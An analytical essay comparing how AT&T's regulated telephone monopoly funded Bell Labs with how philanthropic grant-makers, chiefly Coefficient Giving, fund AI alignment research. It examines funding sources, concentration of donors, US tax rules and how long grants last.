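# Can philanthropy fund long-horizon AI alignment research as the telephone monopoly funded Bell Labs?

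## What did the telephone monopoly give Bell Labs, and what would grants have to replace?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers work at the companies that build AI. Others work at nonprofit groups, which depend on grants. Most of that grant money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smaller foundations, individual donors and some government programmes supply the rest.

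A group funded by grants has to plan around their end dates. Its planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it can count on funding, limits how long a project it can responsibly start. With a year of funding, a director can fairly ask someone to run a set of experiments, but it is harder to defend asking that person to give up a university post for a problem that may take eight years.

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, is the standard example of long-horizon research. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system as a regulated monopoly, set up the Labs in 1925 and supported them in much the same way until an antitrust settlement broke up the company on January 1, 1984. During that time, people at the Labs invented the transistor and the solar cell and developed information theory, the mathematics behind digital communication. A common explanation is that monopoly profits paid for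 this work. Economists call such profits monopoly rent, meaning income above what a firm needs to stay in business, which it earns because it lacks competitors. Whether the Labs' money really was a rent matters for the comparison with philanthropy, because rents, taxes and gifts each stop for different reasons.

### From the telephone bill to the laboratory

AT&T and the companies it owned were called the Bell System. Local operating companies, such as New York Telephone, connected homes and billed customers. The Long Lines division carried long-distance calls, and a subsidiary, Western Electric, made the telephones, cables and switches. Bell Labs, owned equally by AT&T and Western Electric, did research and development for all of them.

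The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised the US Congress, traced the money in 1985. According to OTA's *Effects of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, each operating company paid AT&T a fee under an agreement known as the licence contract, and the fee could take up to 2.5 percent of the company's annual revenue. The contract bought a bundle of things. Mercure, the judge who wrote a later court opinion in a case involving one of the operating companies, listed rights to all of AT&T's patents, to the Labs' research and systems engineering, and to Western Electric's equipment and technology. (Systems engineering meant working out how the parts of the national network should fit together.)

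AT&T kept some of the fee for its own administrative services and passed the rest to the Labs. *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* (Physics Today, February 1976) put the Labs' share at about half, while OTA wrote that about 30 percent went to research, with a further contribution from Long Lines. The figures may differ because the first covers research and development and the second covers research. In 1982, the operating companies paid $464.5 million under the licence contract for fundamental research and systems engineering, according to a study of innovation in telephone services by Bolter, McConnaughey and colleagues.

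Western Electric's money took another path. It paid the Labs to design and develop the specific products that it would go on to manufacture, and this was the larger stream. The operating companies also paid the Labs directly for computer information systems, and the government paid for military work. Combining the 1975 accounts in Physics Today with OTA's figures for 1982 gives this picture:

| Source of the Labs' income | 1975 | 1982 |
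|---|---|---|
| Western Electric, for product design and development | 48.8% | 54% |
| AT&T, for research and systems engineering | 34.1% | 32% |
| Operating companies, paid directly | 9.5% | 11% |
| Government work | 7.5% | 3% |
| Total budget | $656.5 million | about $2 billion |

AT&T paid for basic research, even though Western Electric was the part of the system that made equipment. Bruce Hannay, the Labs' vice-president for research, told Physics Today that nobody could sensibly divide the cost of a basic research programme among particular pieces of equipment, and that trying to would lead to endless argument over what to charge the operating companies. A general fee avoided that argument. It also meant that no product manager could ask what a given physicist had contributed to his product.

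The Labs were big from the beginning. AT&T had kept an in-house research group since 1907, and the staff numbered over 3,600 in 1924, the year before AT&T made the Labs a separate company, according to Startup Intros' *Bell Laboratories*, a business website's profile to be treated with some care. Noll (2015), in *Memories*, his account of working there as an engineer in the 1960s, counts more than 14,000 employees in 1965 and more than 24,000 in 1981. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, gives about 15,000 for the late 1960s and about 25,000 for the early 1980s, when he puts the budget at $2 billion, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. The 1975 budget of $656.5 million was close to the $710 million that the National Science Foundation, a main government funder of American science, had for fiscal 1976.

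Most of this had little to do with the work that made the Labs famous. OTA put research at about 10 percent of the budget, and defined it as projects for which the company foresaw no specific short-term benefit. Noll puts the formal Research Area at about 6 percent of the staff, and puts research spending, including some work in the development departments, at about 12 percent of the budget. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) cites a count of about 1,200 researchers in 1981, or one employee in twenty. Another figure in circulation, 1,300 researchers in a workforce of 24,000, comes from MIT Technology Review and describes the Labs in the late 1990s, years after the monopoly had ended, when the proportion was about the same.

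The Bell companies spent a small share of their revenue on research and development. In the mid-1960s, by Noll's figures, the share was about 2.8 percent, with about 0.3 percent going to research alone, or about nine cents of a $30 monthly bill. For the early 1980s, OTA reports $69 billion of revenue and a $2 billion budget, 10 percent of it for research, which works out to 2.9 percent and 0.3 percent. The share of revenue therefore barely changed over some fifteen years in which the Labs added about 10,000 people, and research grew because the telephone business grew.

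The Labs' funding also held steady as their military work declined. They did a great deal of that work during the Cold War, and in 1971 defence brought in 30 percent of their income. OTA reports that the share had dropped to 2 percent by 1976. Most research organisations would shrink badly if they lost more than a quarter of their income in five years, but the Labs had almost 16,000 employees at the start of 1976, slightly more than in the late 1960s.

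Bell Labs funded its scientists year by year, without long guarantees. Noll describes a formal annual process in which scientists requested equipment, department heads added up and trimmed the requests, and higher management set the funding. Some equipment money lapsed if a department had not taken delivery by December, so departments sometimes arranged, with tacit approval from management, for suppliers to ship empty boxes. A department that overspent had to freeze its spending. Salaries depended on an annual ranking of the technical staff. Formally, then, a department's funding horizon was twelve months, shorter than that of many grants. People could still start work that would take ten years because everyone expected next year's budget to be much like this year's. According to OTA, secure jobs and stable funding meant that researchers had no need to spend time chasing grants.

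### A levy more than a profit

Public regulators set the Bell companies' prices, by a method called rate-of-return regulation. In its simplest form, a company may collect each year

R = E + rB

where R is its revenue, E its expenses for the year (including taxes and the wear on its equipment), B the value of the equipment it has in service, and r the rate of return that the regulator permits. The shareholders' profit is rB. Now add a $10 million research payment to E. The company may collect $10 million more from subscribers, and rB stays as it was. Western Electric's development costs reached the subscriber by a longer road, through the price of the equipment, which became part of B. Real regulation was messier than the formula, since prices changed only when a regulator reviewed them, and a regulator could refuse to allow a cost it thought excessive. But the principle holds: research was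 an allowed cost, and subscribers paid for it.

Telephone subscribers paid for Bell Labs' research and systems engineering through their monthly bills, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs*. The National Research Council describes this funding as a tax, approved by state regulators, on the service revenues of most of the operating companies. MIT Technology Review also wrote of a "research tax" in every phone call and sale.

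AT&T's own accounts also support this. Time magazine reported that the parent company made a net profit of $107.4 million in 1925, the Labs' first year. It paid $81.0 million of that to shareholders as dividends, put $6.0 million into a reserve for contingencies and added the remaining $20.4 million to surplus. None of the profit went to the Labs, so AT&T had deducted whatever it paid them that year before calculating its profit.

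Bell Labs therefore depended on AT&T's monopoly, even though its funding did not come out of profits in the accounting sense. A telephone company with rivals could not have added a research charge to its bills for long, because a rival without a laboratory would have offered the same service for less. AT&T could add the charge because its subscribers had nowhere else to go. OTA compared the operating companies to members of a modern research consortium, except that they had little say over how AT&T spent their contributions and could not withdraw. A less profitable AT&T could have funded the Labs just as well, provided that it kept this power to charge and regulators went on allowing the cost.

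That proviso gave the government leverage over the arrangement, and the government asked for concessions in return. Under a 1956 settlement of an earlier antitrust case, AT&T had to stay out of unregulated businesses such as selling computers, and had to license its patents to any applicant at a reasonable royalty. Harold Greene, the judge who later oversaw the breakup, thought this was fair while it lasted. In OTA's summary of his view, local ratepayers were paying for the research, so AT&T should share "the fruits of its monopoly financing". The public got the transistor cheaply, and AT&T kept its monopoly for another 28 years.

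### Why a monopolist would pay for basic research

AT&T could charge its subscribers for research, but that does not explain why it chose to fund research, because it could have passed on many other costs in the same way.

The usual economic answer begins with Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), which explained why firms tend to spend too little on basic research. Nobody can predict where such research will prove useful, and it is often in an industry far from that of the firm that paid for it. The firm then captures only part of the value it has created, so it funds less research than would be worthwhile for society. Nelson thought that firms working across a wide range of technology would underinvest less, since they were more likely to have a use for a surprising result. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*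 (1962) also concluded that firms underinvest, but based this on the difficulties of selling information. Information is risky to produce and cheap to copy, and buyers cannot judge its value without seeing it, at which point they already have it.

A monopoly can profit from research that would lose money for a smaller firm. Suppose a finding costs $30 million and, once published, would save the country's telephone companies $100 million in total. A firm with a tenth of the market would save $10 million, less than the research cost. The Bell companies, with 85 percent of American telephones, would save $85 million, so the research would be worth funding even though other companies benefited for free. In Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009), Marc Brodsky, a former head of the American Institute of Physics, said that a monopoly could invest in long-term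 research knowing that it would eventually benefit.

Arrow's paper complicates this by also arguing that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a firm in a competitive market would. The monopolist already profits from the old product, and the new one would replace some of that income, whereas a newcomer has no such income to lose. Together, Arrow's and Nelson's arguments imply that a firm like AT&T would have good reason to do research but less reason to sell the results. Regulation is a second complication. A regulated company keeps the savings from a better switch only until the next price review, when the regulator can pass them on to subscribers. If subscribers bore the cost of research and would in time collect much of the benefit, AT&T's shareholders had less to gain or lose than the $85 million suggests, and a lot depended on what its managers wanted to do.

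There is some evidence that Bell Labs' research depended on its executives as well as on the monopoly. Other countries also had telephone monopolies, most of them run by the state, but Gertner points out that their telephone companies did not do this kind of work. John Mayo, a later president of the Labs, told him that one could only speculate about why Mervin Kelly, president in the 1950s, and the executives around him put so much into what Mayo called "the unknown". Hannay told Physics Today that most foreign systems had no manufacturing arm, so no single owner there combined research, production and service. He had an interest in saying so, because he had an antitrust suit to argue against. Either way, a captive market made Bell Labs affordable but not inevitable, since the same revenue could have gone entirely to a competent engineering department.

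The managers also decided what counted as relevant. Research had to bear on communications, and Hannay said they interpreted that generously. In 1976 the Labs employed biophysicists, psychologists, economists and astrophysicists. The managers excluded experimental high-energy physics, though a few theorists worked in that field.

### What the breakup changed

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 and settled in January 1982. When the settlement took effect two years later, AT&T gave up its local operating companies and kept long distance, manufacturing and the Labs. The licence contract ended. According to OTA, AT&T headquarters then paid for research by charging each remaining division an amount based on its size, staff and revenue, under a formula that federal regulators had to approve. About 4,000 of the Labs' people moved to a new AT&T subsidiary that sold equipment and services, and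 3,000 went to Bellcore, a laboratory that the separated local companies owned jointly, which left around 18,000 at the Labs. Managers cut back regulatory economics and social psychology and started work on robotics.

The government's negotiators had recognized that basic research might suffer. According to one summary that OTA quotes, they expected competition to bring enough progress in equipment and services "to more than compensate for the loss of pure research". Judge Greene doubted that there would be any loss.

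For some years the figures supported him. The National Science Foundation asked Noll to measure the effects a few years after the breakup, and he found that research and development had held up well in both funding and staff. His later data, reported by the National Research Council, show that the former Bell companies had about 1,200 researchers in 1981 and about 1,920 in 1997, before the number fell to 1,570 in 2001. Their spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, which is roughly level after inflation because consumer prices nearly doubled. Thirteen years after the breakup, the successor companies employed 60 percent more researchers than the monopoly had, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the breakup destroyed industrial research at Bell.

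Those researchers' work did change. AT&T still charged its businesses for research, the National Research Council notes, but it now had to expect lower prices and a shrinking market share, and managers began to reduce long-term, open-ended work. Competition had already cut AT&T's share of the office switchboard market from 100 percent to 24 percent in eight years, OTA reports. The MIT Technology Review account describes the results by the late 1990s, when the Labs belonged to Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off in 1996. Since the early 1990s, about half the researchers had worked on joint projects with business units, with milestones and timetables. Physics that looked unlikely to affect the business, such as superconductivity, had given way to software. Many senior scientists had quit. Basic research continued on a smaller scale. In one laboratory of about 140 people, nearly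 half the projects still had horizons of more than twenty years.

Bellcore is in some ways the more informative case for grants. Its owners were the same local companies that had paid the licence fee for decades. Their business and the kind of work they funded were much the same as before, but as independent firms they could now withdraw. They agreed to fund the new laboratory for an initial period of about five to seven years, according to the National Research Council, and later sold it to an outside contractor. Bellcore then had to look for other customers, and radically changed the scope and direction of its research.

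The breakup does not fully explain the general decline of such laboratories. Xerox, IBM, General Electric and Westinghouse also moved away from long-term physics from the 1980s on, although no court had broken them up. People who knew the old system told Physics Today that the causes included changes in the tax code, foreign competition, and investors who wanted quick returns. Still, Michael Lubell of the American Physical Society counted monopoly or near-monopoly among the conditions that had let these laboratories flourish, and most of the firms had lost that as well.

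### Slow to use its own inventions

In January 2010 *Physics Today* printed an exchange of letters about how much the monopoly had mattered. Michael Riordan, a historian of physics, defended the old Labs in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010), using the transistor as his example. John Bardeen joined the Labs early in 1946, and his group leader, William Shockley, asked him to find out why their attempts at a semiconductor amplifier kept failing. Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the semiconductor's surface were blocking the electric field. Kelly's managers then encouraged him and Walter Brattain to study those surface states for their own sake. More than a year later, in November 1947, a chance discovery led them to the first working transistor.

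Riordan attributed this patience to the funding. A few pennies of every dollar people spent on toll calls went to research and development at the Labs and Western Electric, he wrote, which is consistent with Noll's 2.8 percent. With this steady income, Kelly could back risky projects that might not pay off for decades, if ever. After the breakup, managers found it increasingly hard to justify research that would not contribute to profits within several years.

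Orville Butler had co-written both the article that prompted the letter and a history of Western Electric. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, agreed that the monopoly could justify basic research and that the competitive company could not, but he objected that AT&T often waited to introduce what the Labs had invented. In the 1950s its products had an average life of about twenty years. By 1996, under competition, people at the company told him that the figure was about six months, and sometimes three. He also thought the delay helped explain the funding, because a monopoly could support disruptive inventions partly by spreading out their introduction until the older equipment had paid for itself. After the breakup, new products reached customers much faster, but they tended to improve existing technology rather than transform it as earlier ones had.

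Other evidence supports him on the delays, though it is uneven. OTA notes that AT&T wrote off its huge network of equipment over 20 to 40 years, which gave it a strong reason not to make that equipment obsolete early. Bolter and colleagues collected examples of delay, such as telephones in colours other than black, which independent companies sold from 1926 and Bell from 1955. They also argue that the lag held back other industries, because businesses waited more than a decade for data links fast enough to make good use of their computers. Mobile telephony is a poor example because AT&T could not have launched the service alone. Gertner writes that engineers at the Labs sketched a cellular network in the late 1940s and began testing one only in the late 1970s, but he also mentions formidable regulatory hurdles, and federal regulators resisted giving up the radio frequencies until the early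 1970s.

Butler's point does not refute Riordan's, and the two men agreed on more than the exchange might suggest, but it does change what one should admire. Bell could fund research for a long time because it could wait for results, but it could also delay improvements for everyone else. Telephone users had some decades of black handsets and slow data lines. AI safety research has less room for such delays, because a method loses much of its value if it sits unused while companies release the systems it was meant for.

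### Five properties to look for in a grant

Bell Labs had a budget of $2 billion in 1982, but most of it paid for designing telephone equipment. Research took about $200 million, or roughly $700 million in today's money at Gertner's rate of conversion. That supported about 1,200 people in the formal research departments and some in development. Matching all of Bell's research would therefore cost a philanthropist roughly $700 million a year, though giving a single group of thirty people the same security would cost a small fraction of that.

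Predictability is the chance that next year's money arrives if the work is going well. It was high at Bell Labs because the operating companies couldn't withdraw their funding and their customers kept making calls. A grant-maker can withdraw, so the relevant questions are how often it renews its grants, how much warning it gives before it stops, and whether one or two people could end the support by changing their minds.

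Telephone money came to Bell Labs in yearly instalments for nearly sixty years, so a grant's stated length is only a partial guide to how far ahead researchers can plan. A young researcher on a five-year grant with no prospect of renewal will need to find another job by the time it ends. A one-year grant that the funder has already renewed nine times may allow more ambitious plans, although the funder has no legal obligation to renew it again.

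Research managers at Bell Labs had freedom because of how AT&T pooled the money. The Labs received the fee as a general sum for research, and managers who had been scientists themselves divided it up within a mission they could interpret broadly. The closest equivalent in philanthropy is general support, a grant that the recipient may spend on any part of its work. With a grant for a named project, the funder largely chooses the problem, and a manager who sees something more promising halfway through has to ask the funder before switching.

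The last property is a payer who benefits from the results and so has a reason to keep paying. The Bell companies used what the Labs produced, and a cheaper, better network brought in more revenue to pay the next year's fee. Companies that sell AI systems, and governments whose citizens use them, could be payers of this kind for alignment research. If the research succeeds, a donor may get the outcome they hoped for, along with everyone else, but no income to pay for more research. But a donor also has no old equipment to protect and no reason to hold back a useful result.

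## Who pays for alignment research outside the AI companies?

Nonprofit alignment research depends on a few voluntary donors, whereas telephone subscribers had to pay for Bell Labs. Most of the donors' money comes from fortunes made in technology, above all at Facebook. It reaches researchers through about a dozen grant-makers, several of which also fund one another.

### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

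Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient's staff find and judge possible grants in about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. They still had about $10 billion in Good Ventures, another $11 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune, and more in donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor can recommend grants).

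Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects it to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Even if the couple paid for all of that, $21 billion would last ten years at that rate without investment returns. Grantees therefore have less reason to worry that Good Ventures will run out of money than that the couple or Coefficient's staff will decide to spend it on something else.

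According to Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

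Technical research accounts for only part of these sums. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger put technical AI safety funding at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, or about 27 and 45 percent of the wider totals. Alignment research itself received less, because technical safety also includes other work, such as ways of containing a system that is trying to get around its safeguards. Some of the growth made up for an earlier delay. Coefficient has acknowledged that it was slow to act on its view that more capable AI systems were making technical safety work more productive.

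Coefficient did not foresee how much it would commit in 2026. In March, Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would put their time into starting organisations that could use more money later. By September, commitments were on course to nearly triple. Grantees will have welcomed the increase, but nobody could have planned a research programme around it.

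The $1 billion is also a total of commitments, and payments may be much lower. Coefficient's staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. About half of Berger's $2 billion was for GiveWell's charities, which leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else. That is not enough for both the more than $1 billion for AI and the $150 million that Coefficient had already committed to biosecurity, unless the two totals count different things. Most likely, the AI total includes all of a multi-year grant in the year it is committed, while Berger was counting what would be paid out in 2026.

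Good Ventures has since promised more money, but for another cause. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced on November 30 that the foundation and Coefficient had raised their commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. He also expected Good Ventures' giving to grow significantly in the coming years. GiveWell can therefore plan two years ahead using a published figure, whereas Coefficient's September post on AI set no budget beyond 2026, only an aim to grow for as long as it found opportunities worth backing.

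### The other grant-makers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Part-time reviewers assess the applications and recommend amounts. In its main 2026 round, the fund had a second donor, Moskovitz, for the first time. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated November 1) puts the round's recommended grants at $63.13 million, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. SFF is the best-known alternative to Coefficient, but nearly half the money in this round came from the same fortune as Coefficient's.

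Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy, pay for Schmidt Sciences, which mainly funds academics. It gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. The head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. It does not seek donations, finds most of its grants through its own research, and invests in companies.

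Other grant-makers distribute money from many donors. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy people on their giving and runs some funds of its own. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly, and runs it more or less alone. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses any from the major AI companies or their employees. It mostly funds efforts to build up AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe.

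The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was often the most important source for individual researchers. It began in 2017 and typically made grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It gave out $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining money. Most of the rest, about $2.8 million, went to existing applicants, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors share one application process and one set of evaluators. Tallinn and Moskovitz also donate through Lightcone Commons.

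The OpenAI Foundation differs from all of these because its wealth is a stake in an AI company. It owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a share that Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued at around $130 billion. It also controls the company, so whether its grants count as outside funding is debatable. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) put its grants for all purposes in 2024 at $7.6 million. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion over the following year for health research and the effects of AI on jobs as well as safety. It had already promised $25 billion for similar causes, without a time frame.

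### What the funders give

Manifund, itself a small platform for funding projects, compiled the figures below. They cover AI safety in a broad sense, including policy and training.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 expected, $ million | Main weakness of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Wider than technical safety; some large grants missing from public records |
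| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; includes biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 2026 is a target from hiring material since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 2026 is a ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target for the year |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Includes some work outside AI; excludes smaller 2026 rounds |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | First round only; overlaps with the LTFF |
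| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2026 is an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | 11 | Extrapolated; Coefficient is one of its funders |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, from the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 | Based on a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Extrapolated; includes some AISTOF grants |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Partly depends on money not yet raised |
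| **Total** | **566.2** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient's entry for 2025 adds $324.3 million from its AI fund to $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, as listed in its public grants database. This total covers a broader range of work than the $351 million Coefficient reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but the database is incomplete. It lists 189 AI grants for 2025, although Berger counted more than 200 in technical safety alone. It also omits Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to an alignment organisation called Resolution in 2026. The two totals for 2025 are fairly close partly because the database's broader scope raises its total while the missing grants lower it.

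The 2026 expectations are less certain than the 2025 figures. SFF estimated that its main round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, less than half of the eventual sum. Lightcone Commons expected $15 million to $25 million at launch, but about $45 million by November. The $40 million figure for AISTOF comes from private communications, while Manifund's own grants database lists $25 million. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in the programme that includes AI safety, but it had not published the recipients by November 1. Longview's 2025 figure of $60 million is firmer because a member of its team gave it publicly. The $75 million figure also in circulation covers all of Longview's causes.

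The table omits some smaller sources. One is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support along with several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Another is the UK government's AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million to which AISTOF and several AI companies contribute. Including such sources would lower Coefficient's share of the 2025 total by a few percentage points at most.

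### Measuring the concentration

Based on the table, Coefficient's share was 72 percent in 2025 ($409 million of $566.2 million), or 69 percent with its own narrower figure of $351 million. Its expected share for 2026 is 54 percent ($1,000 million of $1,852 million).

A single share ignores how the rest of the money is spread. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all the shares:

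H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one funder gives everything, H is 1. If n funders give equal amounts, H is 1/n, so 1/H can be read as the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest shares. For 2025,

H = (409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) / 566.2² = 173,368 / 320,582 = 0.54

which is equivalent to about 1.8 equal funders. The same sum for 2026 is 1,130,922 / 3,429,904, or 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. US antitrust agencies apply this index to markets, and they call a market highly concentrated when H is above 0.18.

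Much of the expected fall in concentration depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is an estimate. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 rises to 62 percent and H rises to 0.42, the equivalent of 2.4 equal funders instead of three. Funding would still be less concentrated than in 2025. Excluding the foundation makes sense for any group that studies OpenAI's systems and does not want to take money from OpenAI's owner.

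The calculation also treats each grant-maker as a separate source of money, but several are not. Adding Moskovitz's $29 million at SFF and about $5 million at Lightcone Commons to Coefficient's total raises the 2026 share to 56 percent. A larger correction goes the other way, because more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures. If its AI grants drew on those donors in the same proportion, Good Ventures supplied about $327 million of them, or 58 percent of the field's total. A research group may therefore lose access to 72 percent of the money if Coefficient's staff stop believing in it, while 58 percent would be at risk if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds.

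Separate donors may also lose money at the same time, which the index does not account for. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. Chen founded Manifund and knows the field's donors, but he gives no figures. The OpenAI Foundation's money certainly depends on AI. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported a $1.5 trillion stock market debut, and many nonprofits now expect donations from Anthropic's founders and employees. Those donations would add many new donors with the same exposure. In early 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, which Forbes India estimated at $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid appearing to profit from the companies their grantees examine. This removes a personal motive, but it does not protect the grants if AI companies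 lose value.

A high score on this index is a warning only when the largest funder can stop paying at will, as Good Ventures can. Bell Labs would score far worse, with an H of 0.94, because 97 percent of its 1982 income came from AT&T and its subsidiaries, but those companies could not withdraw.

### Keeping one funder below half

Many of the groups that Coefficient Giving rates most highly want less than half their money to come from any single source, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Policy groups want this partly for the sake of their reputations. Conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. An alignment laboratory has less need for particular kinds of donors, but it does need to survive losing one. It can keep most of its staff for a while after losing a funder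 that pays for 40 percent of its budget, but it would probably have to close after losing one that pays for 90 percent.

Such a target changes what other donations are worth. Suppose a group will accept at most a fraction c of its budget from Good Ventures, and other donors give it X dollars. The most it can take from Good Ventures is then

X × c / (1 − c)

If Good Ventures can provide at most half of a group's budget, each dollar from other donors allows the group to accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. A group with $2 million from other donors can have a budget of up to $4 million, and another $1 million from a new donor raises that ceiling to $6 million. Coefficient describes this as an implicit match. With a limit of one third, the new donor's $1 million would allow only $500,000 more from Good Ventures. Either limit works as a match only if Good Ventures wants to give more than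 the limit allows. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal dollar-for-dollar matches to push grantees to find other donors.

Partly for this reason, Coefficient estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar of Good Ventures' own AI safety giving. It published that estimate in an appeal for new donors, and no outside group appears to have checked it. The reasoning behind it is sound for a group already at its limit but much weaker for other groups.

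If the donor of $1 million leaves, the group must also give up $1 million from Good Ventures or break its own rule. A strict limit therefore protects a laboratory against its largest funder but makes it more vulnerable to losing its smaller ones, which may be less reliable. Most directors would presumably bend the rule before dismissing researchers.

In 2025, not every group could have met the target of getting at most half its money from Coefficient. That would have required the other funders together to give at least as much as Coefficient, but those in the table gave $157 million and Coefficient gave $409 million. For 2026, the others expect to give $852 million, compared with Coefficient's $1 billion, so the field as a whole could nearly meet the target. If grantees refuse the OpenAI Foundation's money, the others' total drops to $602 million, and many groups will again have to choose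 between independence and growth.

### The public support test

US tax law has a test for charities that depend on too few donors. A charity funded by donations normally has to receive at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. If it fails, the Internal Revenue Service can reclassify it as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules and is harder for other foundations to fund because they have to do extra paperwork. A charity that gets between 10 percent and a third of its support from the public can still pass if it shows that it is trying to attract more. New charities have their first five years to build up a donor base.

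Under the test, gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. Gifts from government bodies and most public charities count in full, unless an earlier donor earmarked the money for that recipient.

If a laboratory raises $50 million over five years, with $40 million from one private foundation and $1 million from each of ten individuals, the individuals' gifts all count as public support. Only $1 million of the foundation's money counts, because the limit is 2 percent of the total. Public support is therefore $11 million, or 22 percent, which is below the one-third threshold, so the laboratory has to argue that it still qualifies. If the $40 million had come from a public charity instead, public support would be 100 percent, even though the laboratory would depend just as much on a single funder.

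The legal limit is looser than the one many grantees set for themselves. A foundation can supply up to about 69 percent of a charity's support if all the rest counts as public, because the other 31 percent plus the 2 percent that counts from the foundation adds up to one third. A group that keeps Good Ventures below half of its support will usually reach one third easily, unless its other money comes from two or three large donors, because the 2 percent cap applies to their gifts too.

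Two groups that rely equally on Tuna and Moskovitz could get opposite results, depending on where the couple's grants come from. The cap applies to gifts from Good Ventures because it is a private foundation. The couple also hold money in donor-advised funds, and grants from those funds have generally counted in full because the charities that manage them are public charities.

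## How long do alignment grants last?

Most of Coefficient Giving's large grants to alignment groups last between eighteen months and three years, and a few have lasted five. These lengths overstate how far ahead a group can plan, because the funded time remaining shrinks every month until the funder renews the grant. How early a group hears about its next grant therefore also matters.

### From first contact to renewal

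The process usually starts when a Coefficient employee, called the grant investigator, notices a promising group and arranges a conversation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then makes a short written case to senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months studying the group's plans and what it would do with grants of different sizes. The group spends about 20 hours on this stage. Complex grants and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. Leadership then normally decides within two weeks.

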